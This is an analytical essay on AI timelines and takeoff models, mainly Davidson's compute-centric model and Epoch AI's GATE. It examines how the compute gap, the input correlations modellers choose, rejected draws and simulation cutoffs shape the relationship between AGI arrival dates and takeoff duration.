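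This option brings AGI forward more when the compute requirement is high, because by the time developers can train such a large system, the world will have a great deal of computing power for running AI. This narrows the gap between arrival dates in high- and low-requirement runs, so the requirement has less influence on when AGI arrives.

### Objections to the gap's effect

The reviewer found it counterintuitive that a smaller gap meant a longer wait for AGI, and advised Davidson to point this out wherever it came up, especially in comparisons of "aggressive" and "conservative" scenarios. Davidson's published summary includes notes explaining that a setting can both speed up takeoff and delay AGI.

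The reviewer had a more serious objection to how Davidson estimated the size of the gap. Davidson combined several kinds of evidence to reach his best guess of four OOMs. For example, GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and ability within and between species suggested about two OOMs.

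The reviewer argued that much of this evidence sets only a minimum for the automation gap. Brain comparisons treat ability as a single scale, but AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, which spreads automation over a wider range of compute. If several lines of evidence each give a minimum, the estimate should be at least the largest of them, not their average. Extrapolations from language models suggested that benchmarks differ by more than four orders of magnitude, and tasks that require reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) might add another four.

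A gap of more than eight OOMs would make takeoff much longer than Davidson's best guess. In the FTM, it would also bring AGI sooner if the requirement stayed at 10^36. But that requirement allows a gap of less than nine OOMs, so someone persuaded by the reviewer might reasonably raise the requirement too. If they raised it far enough, AGI could arrive later than in Davidson's forecast despite the wider gap.

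The critic who raised the problem of data also examined the FTM's code and found that changing the gap rescales the whole range of automation, not just the 20% threshold. In OOMs, the point where the first tasks become automatable is 1.5 times as far below the AGI requirement as the 20% threshold is. With Davidson's best guesses, the first tasks become automatable six OOMs below the AGI requirement.

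The critic considered a forecaster who decides that the hardest tasks are harder to automate than they had thought, but who doesn't change their mind about the easiest 20%. In the FTM, this means raising the compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, which leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32. But the start of automation falls from 10^30 to about 3 × 10^28, so the "wake-up" in investment comes about 2.5 years earlier. It is hard to see why automation should start earlier when the forecaster has only changed their mind about the hardest tasks.

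The critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20% no longer depended on the gap. In this revised version, the same change did not move wake-up, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. Another test lowered the compute requirement to about 10^32 and almost eliminated the gap, to represent a single algorithmic trick that takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. AGI came just over a year sooner in the original FTM and 3.4 years sooner in the revised version. In the original, the test delayed wake-up by three years, which cancelled much of the benefit of the lower requirement.

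Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% threshold, they should be more bunched below it too. The critic acknowledged this as a drawback of the revised code but thought the amount of bunching could still differ between the two ranges. Davidson's reply supports some link between the ranges, but not the exact proportions in the code. Those proportions probably overstate the gap's effect on the arrival date if the difficulty of easy and hard tasks varies more independently than the FTM assumes.

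The critic also questioned whether the trade-off would hold outside the model. A user of the FTM can widen the gap and leave everything else unchanged, but in reality whatever makes takeoff slow may delay AGI in other ways. For example, if the last tasks are hard to automate, abundant AI labour on the easy ones may also be a poor substitute for the human labour that research still needs.

The critic widened the gap from four OOMs to seven, made research tasks poorer substitutes for one another and removed the option of thinking for longer. Takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later, even though the training requirement hadn't changed. The result is consistent with Davidson's finding, which was about changing the gap alone. But someone who learns that takeoff will be slow needs to know why before concluding that AGI will come sooner.

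### A toy example

A toy model can show how the opposing effects combine. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not a simplified set of FTM results. Let R and G be the requirement and the gap, measured in OOMs above or below their averages. Let T and D be the arrival date and takeoff duration, measured in years above or below theirs:

T = 2R − 1.5G

D = G + dR

Arrival is the end of takeoff, as in Davidson's scatter plot. An extra OOM of gap makes takeoff one year longer and brings AGI 1.5 years sooner, which matches Davidson's trade-off. The number d is the direct effect of the requirement on duration, for example through the share of chips. Let R have a standard deviation of 3 OOMs and G a standard deviation of 1.5. The covariance of date and duration is then

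cov(T, D) = 2d × var(R) + (2 − 1.5d) × cov(R, G) − 1.5 × var(G)

The last term is the gap's negative contribution. If d = 0 and the inputs are independent, the other terms are zero and the covariance is −1.5 × 2.25 = −3.375. Later arrival then goes with a shorter takeoff, even though the requirement varies twice as much as the gap, because the requirement affects only the arrival date in this case.

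Suppose instead that high requirements tend to come with wide gaps, either because the requirement caps the gap or because the modellers imposed a correlation between them. If their correlation is r, then cov(R, G) = 3 × 1.5 × r = 4.5r. With d still zero, the covariance of date and duration is 9r − 3.375, which is positive when r exceeds 0.375.

A direct effect of the compute requirement on takeoff duration can also make the covariance positive. With d = 0.3, each OOM of requirement adds about three and a half months to takeoff. The covariance is then 5.4 − 3.375 = +2.025 even if the inputs are independent, and it is positive for any d above about 0.19. The table shows the two effects separately and together.

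| Direct effect d (years per OOM) | Correlation between R and G | Covariance of T and D | Correlation between T and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.375 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +1.125 | +0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +2.025 | +0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | +5.513 | +0.50 |

The sign of the correlation also depends on how uncertain the modellers are about each input. In the third row, reducing the standard deviation of the requirement from 3 OOMs to 2 changes the covariance from +2.025 to −0.975. Better evidence about the requirement could therefore turn a positive correlation negative without any change in how AI development works. If the requirement were known exactly, only the gap would vary, and the correlation would be −1.

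The correlation here also depends on which milestone is used as the arrival date. The start date is T − D, so its covariance with duration is cov(T, D) − var(D). In the third row, that is 2.025 − 3.06 = −1.035, so the correlation is positive for T but negative for the start date. In the fourth row, it is positive for both dates.

The coefficient of 2 on the requirement is probably somewhat low, because it matches the net effect in Davidson's table of dates rather than the effect with the gap held fixed. Raising it to 2.5, the figure from the two-rate model, would lower the threshold for r from 0.375 to 0.3.

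The toy model is linear, but growth in the FTM accelerates as AI automates research and slows when the share of chips reaches its cap. The toy model has no hard limit on the gap, so it allows combinations of low requirements and wide gaps that Davidson excluded. It ignores the possible shortage of chips to run AGIs when the requirement is very low. It omits investment growth, returns to research and every other input that varied in the Monte Carlo runs, so its correlations don't estimate the one in Davidson's scatter plot.

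## Correlations chosen by the modellers and runs that are discarded

In the FTM's Monte Carlo runs, high AGI training requirements tend to come with wide effective FLOP gaps, which raises the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration. This pairing comes partly from Davidson's choice to correlate the inputs and partly from his rejection of draws that implied AI could already do too much, not from the model's growth equations. He also excluded runs that had not reached full automation by 2100 from the takeoff statistics. The AI Futures Project correlated some of its inputs too.

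### How to draw correlated inputs

A modeller can correlate two inputs without changing the distribution of either. Dorsch, in *Correlated Sampling Made Easy*, describes a general method:

1. Draw two numbers from normal distributions that have the chosen correlation.
2. Convert each number to its percentile.
3. Give each input the value at that percentile of its own distribution.

For the first step, a computer can draw two independent standard normal numbers, Z₁ and Z₂, and calculate

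X₁ = Z₁

X₂ = rZ₁ + √(1 − r²) × Z₂

where r is the chosen correlation. Suppose X₁ determines the training requirement, X₂ determines the gap and r is 0.5. If Z₁ is 1 and Z₂ is 0, the requirement takes its 84th percentile and the gap its 69th. Suppose also that half of all gaps lie evenly between one and four OOMs and the other half evenly between four and eight. The 69th percentile is then a gap of about 5.5 OOMs. With r at zero, the same Z₁ and Z₂ would have given the median gap of four.

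The textbook chapter *Copulas* calls this kind of link a Gaussian copula. It depends only on the correlations, not on the distributions of the individual inputs. Setting every correlation to zero makes the inputs independent.

Another method is to draw each input separately and then reorder the lists until their ranks have the desired correlation, as aggregate's *The Iman-Conover Method* explains. Reordering changes how the values are paired but keeps the same values in each list. Epoch AI's code for the FTM takes rank correlations as settings, and either method could produce them, at least approximately.

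Changing the pairing of the inputs is enough to change the correlation between the outputs. Let T be the arrival date and D the takeoff duration, and suppose each depends roughly linearly on two inputs. If raising input 1 by one unit changes T by a₁ years and D by b₁ years, and input 2 has effects a₂ and b₂, then

cov(T, D) = a₁b₁ var(X₁) + a₂b₂ var(X₂) + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) cov(X₁, X₂)

The toy example with the requirement and the gap is a special case of this formula. The model's equations determine the a's and b's, but the modeller chooses the variances and the covariance of the inputs, and the last term alone can make the outputs correlated.

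### The correlations in the FTM

Davidson listed three input correlations as the most important. He made the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment strongly correlated because he expected that if, for example, spending on software research grew quickly, spending on hardware research would too. Faster growth in any kind of investment tends to bring AGI sooner and shorten takeoff, so this choice should make the correlation between date and duration more positive.

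An invented example shows how much the chosen correlations could matter. Suppose there are three growth rates, and that lowering any of them by one standard deviation delays arrival by two years and lengthens takeoff by one. Suppose also that the other inputs add independent variation, with a standard deviation of five years for the date and two for the duration. If the three growth rates are independent, the correlation between date and duration is 0.37. If each pair of growth rates has a correlation of 0.8, it rises to 0.61. The standard deviation of takeoff duration also rises, from 2.6 years to 3.4, because slow growth in one area is less often offset by fast growth in another.

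This effect would be weaker if arrival meant the start of takeoff. The faster growth that Davidson had to guess at comes only after wake-up, and the median wake-up date in the main runs is 2036.6, less than two years before the median date for automating 20% of tasks. The surge in investment therefore has little time to affect when takeoff starts, and uncertainty about it probably changes the date of full automation mostly by making takeoff longer or shorter.

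Davidson also imposed a medium correlation between the AGI training requirement and the gap. He reasoned that AGI might need a kind of training that uses a lot of compute, such as "long horizon" training, in which the AI has to think for a long time about each piece of data. Thinking for a month instead of ten seconds takes about five more orders of magnitude of compute. If AGI needs this kind of training but training with less compute is enough for 20% of tasks, both the requirement and the gap will be large.

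This correlation makes a late arrival more likely to come with a long takeoff. It also makes extreme arrival dates less common, because a wide gap brings AGI sooner for a given requirement and so offsets some of the delay that a high requirement causes. A wide gap and a high requirement both lengthen takeoff, so pairing them makes takeoff durations more spread out.

The third correlation, also medium, is between the training requirement and investment growth. Davidson thought that if AGI needed less compute, investment would start from a lower base and could more easily grow fast. Low requirements therefore tend to come with fast growth. Since both bring AGI sooner and shorten takeoff, this also raises the correlation between date and duration. Unlike the link between the requirement and the gap, it makes both extreme dates and extreme durations more common.

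In a footnote on the Open Philanthropy version of the page, Davidson wrote that he thought he had overestimated the correlations between the inputs, "extremizing the tail outcomes". He added that his sampling method had the opposite effect, because it never drew a value outside the range from conservative to aggressive.

Those two errors may roughly cancel in the percentiles for takeoff duration, but they may not cancel in the correlation between date and duration. All three main input correlations raise that correlation, so exaggerating them probably made it too positive. The limits on the inputs have no consistent effect on it, because they restrict both investment growth, which contributes to a positive correlation, and the gap, which contributes to a negative one. They don't apply to the training requirement.

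### Draws that the FTM rejects

Some combinations of inputs imply that AI was already doing far more in 2023 than it actually was. Davidson rejected any draw in which AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. When a draw failed, he kept its training requirement and redrew the other inputs until the combination passed.

He supported the 1% limit with an estimate that AI that had automated 1% of cognitive tasks would be adding about $0.5 trillion a year to GDP, whereas estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. The 5% limit would be harder to keep in a rerun with a later start date, because the forecaster behind the 2025 recalibration thought the true share might already be as high as 10%.

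The training requirement already limits the gap, and this rule lowers the limit, because the first automatable tasks are 1.5 times as far below the requirement, in OOMs, as the 20% threshold is. Davidson put the largest training run at the time at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the first tasks have to lie above that level, the gap can be at most about 7.7 OOMs with a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, 4.3 with 10^31 and 2.3 with 10^28. These limits are rough, and the 5% limit on AI research could lower them further.

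The rule therefore removes few gaps from runs with high requirements and many from runs with low ones. Davidson reported that the rule reduced the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortened the median takeoff from the best guess of five years to about four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened the median takeoff further, to about three years.

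Rejecting draws can create a correlation between two inputs even when they are drawn independently. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 10^30 or 10^36, and the gap is equally likely to be two, four or six OOMs. A requirement of 10^30 allows a gap of at most 3.7 OOMs, so the modeller redraws the gap until it is two. A requirement of 10^36 allows all three gaps. The average gap is then two OOMs for the low requirement and four for the high one, and the correlation between requirement and gap rises from zero to 0.65.

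Keeping the requirement fixed also makes AGI arrive earlier on average in this example. If the modeller had thrown out the whole draw and started again, only a quarter of the accepted runs would have had the low requirement, instead of half. Davidson explained that Cotra's distribution already accounted for AI not seeming close to transformative in 2020. Redrawing the requirement would have counted the same evidence twice.

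The rule also explains how the rerun with a median requirement of 10^31 could have smaller gaps than the main runs. A rank correlation links a requirement's rank among requirements to a gap's rank among gaps. Lowering every requirement by five OOMs does not change these ranks, so the typical gap would shrink only if the modeller also rejected some draws. Many more draws must have failed the test in the rerun, because the limit at its median requirement is close to Davidson's best-guess gap of four.

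Fewer wide gaps in early runs should make the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration more positive, but the rule may also have a smaller, opposite effect. It rejects runs that combine low requirements with a large advantage for AI in automating AI research, because AI would already have automated more than 5% of that research in those runs. Such an advantage shortens takeoff in the economy, so the rule removes some of the fastest takeoffs from the early runs.

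Unlike the imposed correlations, the rejection rule is based on an observation about the world. AI had not automated a tenth of the economy by 2023, so including runs in which it had would make the results worse. The resulting correlation still depends on the exact limits and on how the code spreads the first tasks below the 20% threshold. The critic who examined the code disputed this spread, and changing it would change which gaps the rule allows.

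### Runs that don't finish by 2100

About 89% of the main runs reach full automation by 2100, and only those count towards the percentiles for takeoff duration. For the other 11%, the simulation shows that AGI arrives late or never, but not how long takeoff lasts.

Some of the missing takeoffs are certainly long. AI can automate 20% of tasks by 2088.2 in 90% of all runs, but only 89% reach full automation by 2100. So about 1% of runs, or roughly a hundred, must have been in takeoff for almost 12 years when the simulation stopped. Others may have started a takeoff after 2088, which could have been short, or never started one.

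The missing takeoffs have little effect on the median. The median for all runs would be at the 56th percentile of the published distribution if every missing takeoff were longer than the published median, and at the 44th if every one were shorter. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a range of about 2.4 to 3.5 years, compared with the reported 2.9. The upper tail is much less certain. If all the missing takeoffs were very long, more than a tenth of all runs would have takeoffs longer than any in the published distribution.

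Leaving out runs that end after 2100 affects the correlation differently depending on which date the analyst uses. In Davidson's scatter plot, it cuts off the right-hand side. This narrows the range of dates, which usually weakens a correlation if the pattern continues beyond the cut. It doesn't change the distribution of durations among runs that finish in a given earlier year, such as 2070.

Using the start of takeoff biases the correlation between start date and duration. A takeoff that starts in 2060 counts if it lasts less than 40 years, but one that starts in 2095 counts only if it lasts less than five. Late starts would therefore appear to have shorter takeoffs even if start date and duration were independent, making the correlation more negative. Running the simulation for longer would reduce this bias.

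The cutoff also complicates the comparison with the rerun. The rerun's 90th percentile for full automation is 2054.9, so fewer than 10% of its runs are missing, compared with 11% of the main runs. If the missing runs mostly have long takeoffs, lowering the training requirement shortened takeoff by somewhat more than the difference between the published medians.

### Coding ability and research taste in the AI Futures Model

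The AI Futures Project imposed a correlation between the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. It gave two reasons why runs with early arrival dates tend to have fast takeoffs in its model: this correlation, and the fact that some parameters increase the effects of automation both before and after the Superhuman Coder (SC) milestone. The post introducing the model doesn't state the size of the correlation or justify it, and refers readers to a separate analysis of the results.

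This correlation could matter a great deal, because date and duration depend mainly on different inputs. According to a commenter's summary in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the inputs that most affect the date of the Automated Coder (AC) include how quickly the length of coding tasks AI can complete is doubling, and whether each doubling comes more easily than the last. The time from AC to ASI is very sensitive to how much research taste improves with each doubling of effective compute. If values that bring AC earlier tend to occur with values that shorten takeoff, early arrival will go with fast takeoff even if nothing in the equations connects them.

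Coding and research taste could plausibly be linked. The same commenter suggested that they might be opposite ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones, in which case a training method that helps with one should help with the other. Another commenter argued that research taste comes from experience with experiments and becomes outdated as the field advances. If so, taste might lag even if coding improved quickly, particularly if computing power limited the number of experiments.

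The model would probably still produce a positive correlation without the imposed one. The first commenter noticed that making successive doublings of task length harder also lengthened takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers guessed that this happened only because takeoff started later, when computing power was growing more slowly. The modeller tested this by delaying AC in two runs, once by making successive doublings harder and once by making the current doubling time longer. AC arrived in January 2040 in one run and December 2039 in the other, and takeoff lasted four years and two months in both.

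The modeller concluded that the guess was right, but noted that these settings can also affect takeoff by making the automation of coding more gradual. The test used a few individual runs and produced no correlation coefficient, but it suggests a link between late arrival and slow takeoff that doesn't depend on how the modellers paired the inputs.

### What a rerun with independent inputs would show

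Neither Davidson's summary nor the AI Futures Project's post reports a rerun with the inputs sampled independently. Davidson's second set of runs changed the training requirement instead. He ranked the parameters by varying one input at a time, which can't show the effect of sampling two inputs jointly.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes a model based on the AI Futures Model, but with mostly independent inputs and eight parameters instead of 33. Because the equations also changed, comparing the two models wouldn't isolate the effect of the input correlations. METR's model doesn't rely on full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, which drive the fastest outcomes in the AI Futures Model.

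A direct test should be easy for the FTM. According to Epoch AI's instructions, users can adjust the input correlations in a spreadsheet, so someone could set them all to zero, change nothing else and rerun the Monte Carlo simulation. With 10,000 runs, the random error in a correlation coefficient is only about 0.01, so even a change of 0.05 would be clear. A third set of runs with every input correlation halved would also be useful, because Davidson thought he had set them too high.

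The rejection rule should stay on in all three sets. Without it, some draws would put the 20% threshold below the largest existing training run. Takeoff would then have begun before the simulation started, so its duration would be unknown. But the rule recreates part of the link between the requirement and the gap, so setting the imposed correlations to zero would not make the accepted inputs fully independent. The analyst could measure how much of the link comes from the rule by comparing the correlation between the requirement and the gap before and after rejection.

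If the correlation between date and duration stayed about the same with the imposed correlations removed, it would come mainly from the model's equations, the ranges of the inputs and the rejection rule. If it fell sharply, the published pattern would depend heavily on Davidson's judgement about which inputs go together. That wouldn't make the pattern wrong, because treating the inputs as independent is also a judgement, and often a less realistic one. For example, a boom in spending on AI software probably makes a boom in spending on AI chips more likely.

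## What GATE reports and what can be inferred from it

Epoch AI's paper and documentation for GATE don't include a joint distribution of arrival dates and takeoff durations, so they don't provide a correlation between the two. The evidence is a few single runs, some general statements about how the model behaves, and its equations. Most of the assumptions users can change seem to move date and duration in the same direction, partly because investment in GATE depends on how soon AI is expected to pay off.

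### A planner who looks ahead

GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" to do them. The macroeconomic module calculates output from human workers, digital workers and capital, and part of that output pays for more AI.

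GATE's planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it. In the FTM, by contrast, investment follows set growth rates. By default, GATE's planner knows exactly how much compute each task will take to automate, so it invests long before AI earns much. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output. The reward for investing is a large part of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year. Actual investment in 2025 was far lower, so the early years of a default run are not a realistic forecast. Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own views.

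The planner's foresight creates a link between date and duration that the FTM lacks. At GATE's default discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 61% of its full value, and one thirty years away for about 22%. If AGI is easy to develop, the planner has more reason to invest heavily right away, which brings AGI even sooner and speeds up takeoff. This should make the correlation more positive. But if AGI is far off, the planner might wait and spend heavily just before takeoff, because chips become cheaper over time and the existing stock shrinks by 30% a year. A late arrival could then come with a fairly fast takeoff.

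AI affects research in GATE only by making the world richer, because the equations for hardware and software progress depend on research spending and have no separate term for AI researchers. Returns to that spending diminish steeply, so ten times the spending makes efficiency grow only about 1.4 times as fast.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to this in a review published by Epoch AI. He couldn't tell how the model accounted for AI speeding up research, and he found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that GATE can't produce a "software intelligence explosion" as people usually describe it. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%. GATE therefore can't produce the very fast takeoffs that some other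 models do, whatever their arrival dates.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

Let c be the effective compute of the largest training run, R the AGI training requirement and G the gap over which automation rises, all measured in OOMs. The share of tasks that AI can automate is then

10% if c is below R − G

10% + 90% × (c − R + G) / G if c is between R − G and R

100% if c is above R

GATE's default requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP. The AI Futures Project pointed out that this figure, like the FTM's, comes from biological anchors. Any agreement between the two models' dates is therefore not independent confirmation.

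Users set the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the requirement. That distance is 10.8 OOMs and the default fraction is 55%, so the default gap is 5.9 OOMs. Automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further OOM adds about 15 percentage points. Going from automating 20% of tasks to 100% takes 5.3 OOMs, compared with four in Davidson's best guess for the FTM. The milestones differ, however, because GATE's tasks include physical work, even though it doesn't model robots.

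As in the FTM, using more computation to run AI can make up for a smaller training run. The defaults allow up to five OOMs of extra runtime computation, which can replace 2.5 OOMs of training computation. The largest training run therefore needs to reach only about 10^34 FLOP for full automation.

### Why there is no sampled distribution

GATE has no published Monte Carlo analysis like the one Epoch AI released for the FTM. The *GATE* paper gives a default value and a plausible range for each parameter, but no results from random draws. Epoch AI's documentation mentions a sensitivity analysis only as a future plan.

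Each GATE run produces a single path, even with the two features that could be mistaken for a sampled distribution. The first is a set of presets that put the parameters at their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile values. The run with every input at its 95th percentile is far more extreme than the 95th percentile of outcomes would be. The second is the "uncertainty" add-on, in which the planner doesn't know how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. This changes how much the planner invests, but the true number is fixed in advance.

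A Monte Carlo analysis of GATE would take a lot of computation. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), one of the model's developers described GATE as having "over forty parameters", a "clunky" solver and add-ons that can make the simulation especially unstable. Unlike the FTM, which moves forward one step at a time, GATE has to solve for the whole path at once, because the best investment today depends on what the planner will do later. Its solver adjusts 800 numbers, five for each of 160 years, until it can't improve the planner's outcome or reaches a stopping limit. An analysis with ten thousand runs would repeat this search for each one. Greenblatt found the online version slow, and with one of his settings the simulation never finished.

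Failed runs could also bias the results. According to the paper, a very small gap makes automation "jumpy" and the solver unreliable. Fast takeoffs come from small gaps, so discarding failed runs would remove some of the fastest takeoffs from the sample. The solver's one-year steps are too coarse to measure a takeoff that lasts a few months.

A much smaller sample of 400 runs would still be informative, because the random error in the correlation coefficient would be about 0.05. As with the FTM, though, the correlation would depend on how the modeller sampled the inputs.

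### Dates in the published runs

According to the launch post for *GATE*, even with modest returns to research, the world can build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as automation spreads. These statements summarise the model's behaviour and don't give a date and a duration from the same run.

Potlogea and Ho gave a more specific date, reporting that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default run. They also found that growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, which suggests that the default run reaches about 30% automation in 2027. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished by the 23% figure, and Potlogea and Ho themselves called it "far too aggressive to be plausible".

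One reason for the early start is that the planner can move computing power from running AI to training it. The model begins with about 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, 200 times the size of the largest training run. Putting most of that into training for a year would bring the largest run close to the point where automation starts to rise.

If takeoff starts almost immediately in most runs, the date of full automation is little more than the starting year plus the takeoff duration. The date and the duration would then be strongly correlated just because the date includes the duration.

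### The requirement and the gap

The table below shows what GATE's automation function implies if the largest training run grows by one OOM a year. It is a simplified calculation, not output from GATE, and it leaves out the planner's response. Years count from the start of 2025, and takeoff here is the time from 10% to 100% of tasks being automated.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Gap fraction | Gap (OOMs) | Years until takeoff starts | Takeoff duration (years) | Years until full automation |
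|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 55% | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 10^36.5 | 55% | 5.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| 10^41 | 55% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 10^36.5 | 40% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 10^36.5 | 80% | 8.6 | Already started | 8.3 remaining | 8.3 |

Raising the requirement alone delays AGI and lengthens takeoff, even with constant growth, because GATE defines the gap as a fraction of the distance to the requirement. Davidson had to impose this link in the FTM. A user who lowered the requirement to 10^33 would need a fraction of 81% to keep a gap of 5.9 OOMs, just above the recommended range of 40% to 80%.

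GATE's limits on technology should strengthen this pattern. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and hardware 100,000 times. Progress slows as it approaches these limits. When software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, it improves at half the rate it otherwise would. If the requirement is high, more of takeoff happens after progress has slowed.

By contrast, with constant growth, a wider gap (set by the gap fraction) makes takeoff start earlier and last longer but leaves the date of full automation unchanged. In the full model, early automation would raise output, some of which the planner would reinvest, so full automation should come somewhat sooner, as it does in the FTM. This effect may be weaker in GATE than in the FTM because research responds so little to extra spending. Variation in the gap should therefore make the correlation more negative,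 especially if the arrival date is the start of takeoff.

The straight line between 10% and 100% is also a simplification. The *GATE* paper cites evidence that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Even with the most efficient software the defaults allow, full automation takes a training run of about 10^30 physical FLOP. The limit could therefore take effect during takeoff, which would delay full automation and lengthen takeoff without changing when it starts.

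### The cost of expanding quickly

In GATE, chips cost more the faster the planner tries to add them. With the default adjustment timescale of two years, the cost equation gives the following prices, as multiples of the chips' price without any rush.

| New compute added in a year | Exponent 3 | Exponent 4 (default) | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the existing stock | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Equal to the existing stock | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
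| Twice the existing stock | 10 | 39 | 156 |

A higher exponent slows the growth of compute both before and during takeoff, so AGI should arrive later and takeoff should last longer. Uncertainty about the exponent therefore contributes to a positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration.

Steeply rising costs also limit how much the planner's foresight matters. At the default exponent, adding twice the existing stock in a year costs 7.8 times as much in total as adding an amount equal to it. Large differences in spending therefore lead to much smaller differences in the growth of compute. Waiting to build everything just before takeoff is also expensive, which makes a late but fast takeoff less likely.

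Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on how long it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent is closer to a guess: Epoch AI reasoned that the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand, so it assumed that costs rise more steeply than those for ordinary capital. In another review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called some of the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer explanation of the formulas.

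### Investor uncertainty

By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Potlogea and Ho tested a version in which the planner saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Together with an adjustment for research spillovers, this cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. They gave no dates for the run, but the cost equation suggests a modest delay. If the planner cut chip spending in the same proportion, the stock of compute would grow only about 15% more slowly.

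The planner learns the truth once AI passes 30% of tasks, and then has no reason to hold back investment. The effect on takeoff duration depends on where takeoff begins. If it begins at 20% of tasks, part of the cautious period falls within takeoff, so takeoff starts later and probably lasts longer. If it begins at 30%, takeoff still starts later but might be about as fast as in the default run. In that case, variation in investors' doubts would widen the spread of dates without adding much to the correlation.

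Epoch AI's paper and documentation differ slightly in how investors update their beliefs. In the documentation's example, investors start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80% and a 20% chance that it never stops. Once AI passes half, the documentation divides the rejected 50% equally between the other two outcomes, which leaves a 45% chance of full automation. The paper's formula keeps the remaining probabilities in proportion, which gives 40%. The documentation's version would make investors a little bolder in the middle of takeoff.

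### Research spillovers

AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, so they may do less of it than the planner would. GATE represents this with a "wedge" that reduces the apparent return to research spending. Golub thought such wedges, including taxes and subsidies, could have large effects on timelines. Potlogea and Ho reported that a wedge of 10 barely changed initial AI investment.

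The research equations help explain why. With a wedge of 10, the planner treats only a tenth of its research spending as effective, but returns diminish so steeply that the expected rate of progress falls by only about 28%.

The wedge's effect on the actual rate of progress is unclear. According to the paper's account of the solver, the wedge affects only the planner's expectations, and research turns out to be more productive than planned. According to the documentation, it also lowers the real return, which would make research up to 28% slower for the same spending. In both versions the planner never corrects its mistake, so the slowdown lasts throughout the run. A larger wedge should therefore mean a later arrival and a longer takeoff.

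Golub also questioned whether companies do too little AI research. They might do too much if they are racing for a monopoly, and others bear some of the risks they create. Stronger incentives to invest would bring AGI sooner and make takeoff faster, so either distortion contributes to a positive correlation.

### Labour reallocation

The remaining add-on stops people from changing jobs when AI takes over their tasks. By default, they move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do, which eases the bottleneck. For example, suppose AI can do 40% of tasks and its labour is unlimited, but ordinary capital is fixed. GATE's production function then implies that output rises by a factor of up to 2.3 if workers can move and 1.7 if they can't.

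This restriction has little direct effect before takeoff, because AI has displaced few workers by then. During takeoff it leaves less output to reinvest, so takeoff should last longer and full automation should come later. The start date would change mainly if the planner foresaw the smaller gains and invested less beforehand. Varying this restriction therefore makes takeoff duration correlate strongly with the date of full automation, but only weakly with the start of takeoff.

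Potlogea and Ho combined the restriction with the research wedge and investor uncertainty. In that run, world output still grew 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and growth exceeded 30% around full automation. Their comparison plots growth against the share of tasks automated, not time, so it doesn't show how much later the run finished or how long its takeoff lasted.

Golub's broader concern about bottlenecks was that GATE's substitution parameter is fixed, like the FTM's, while he expected the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improved. AI that first helps experienced workers might later supervise or replace them. If bottlenecks eased as AI advanced, the later part of takeoff would speed up, but its start date would change little. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that its treatment is too simple. Potlogea and Ho were more reluctant to add further bottlenecks just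 because the default results looked extreme, since that might amount to forcing a particular answer.

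## From AI 2027's separate simulations to the AI Futures Model's joint forecast

Unlike GATE's published results, the forecasts behind *AI 2027* came from random draws, but they could not show whether early arrival goes with fast takeoff because the date and the duration were simulated separately. One simulation produced the arrival date of the Superhuman Coder (SC), and the other produced the time from SC to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Model replaced both in December 2025. Each of its runs produces both a date and a duration, and the AI Futures Project reports a positive correlation between the two.

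### AI 2027's two simulations

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would develop an SC. Its simpler method extended the trend in AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025, the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Each simulation run drew the time horizon an SC would need, its current doubling time, and whether later doublings would get faster, get slower or stay the same.

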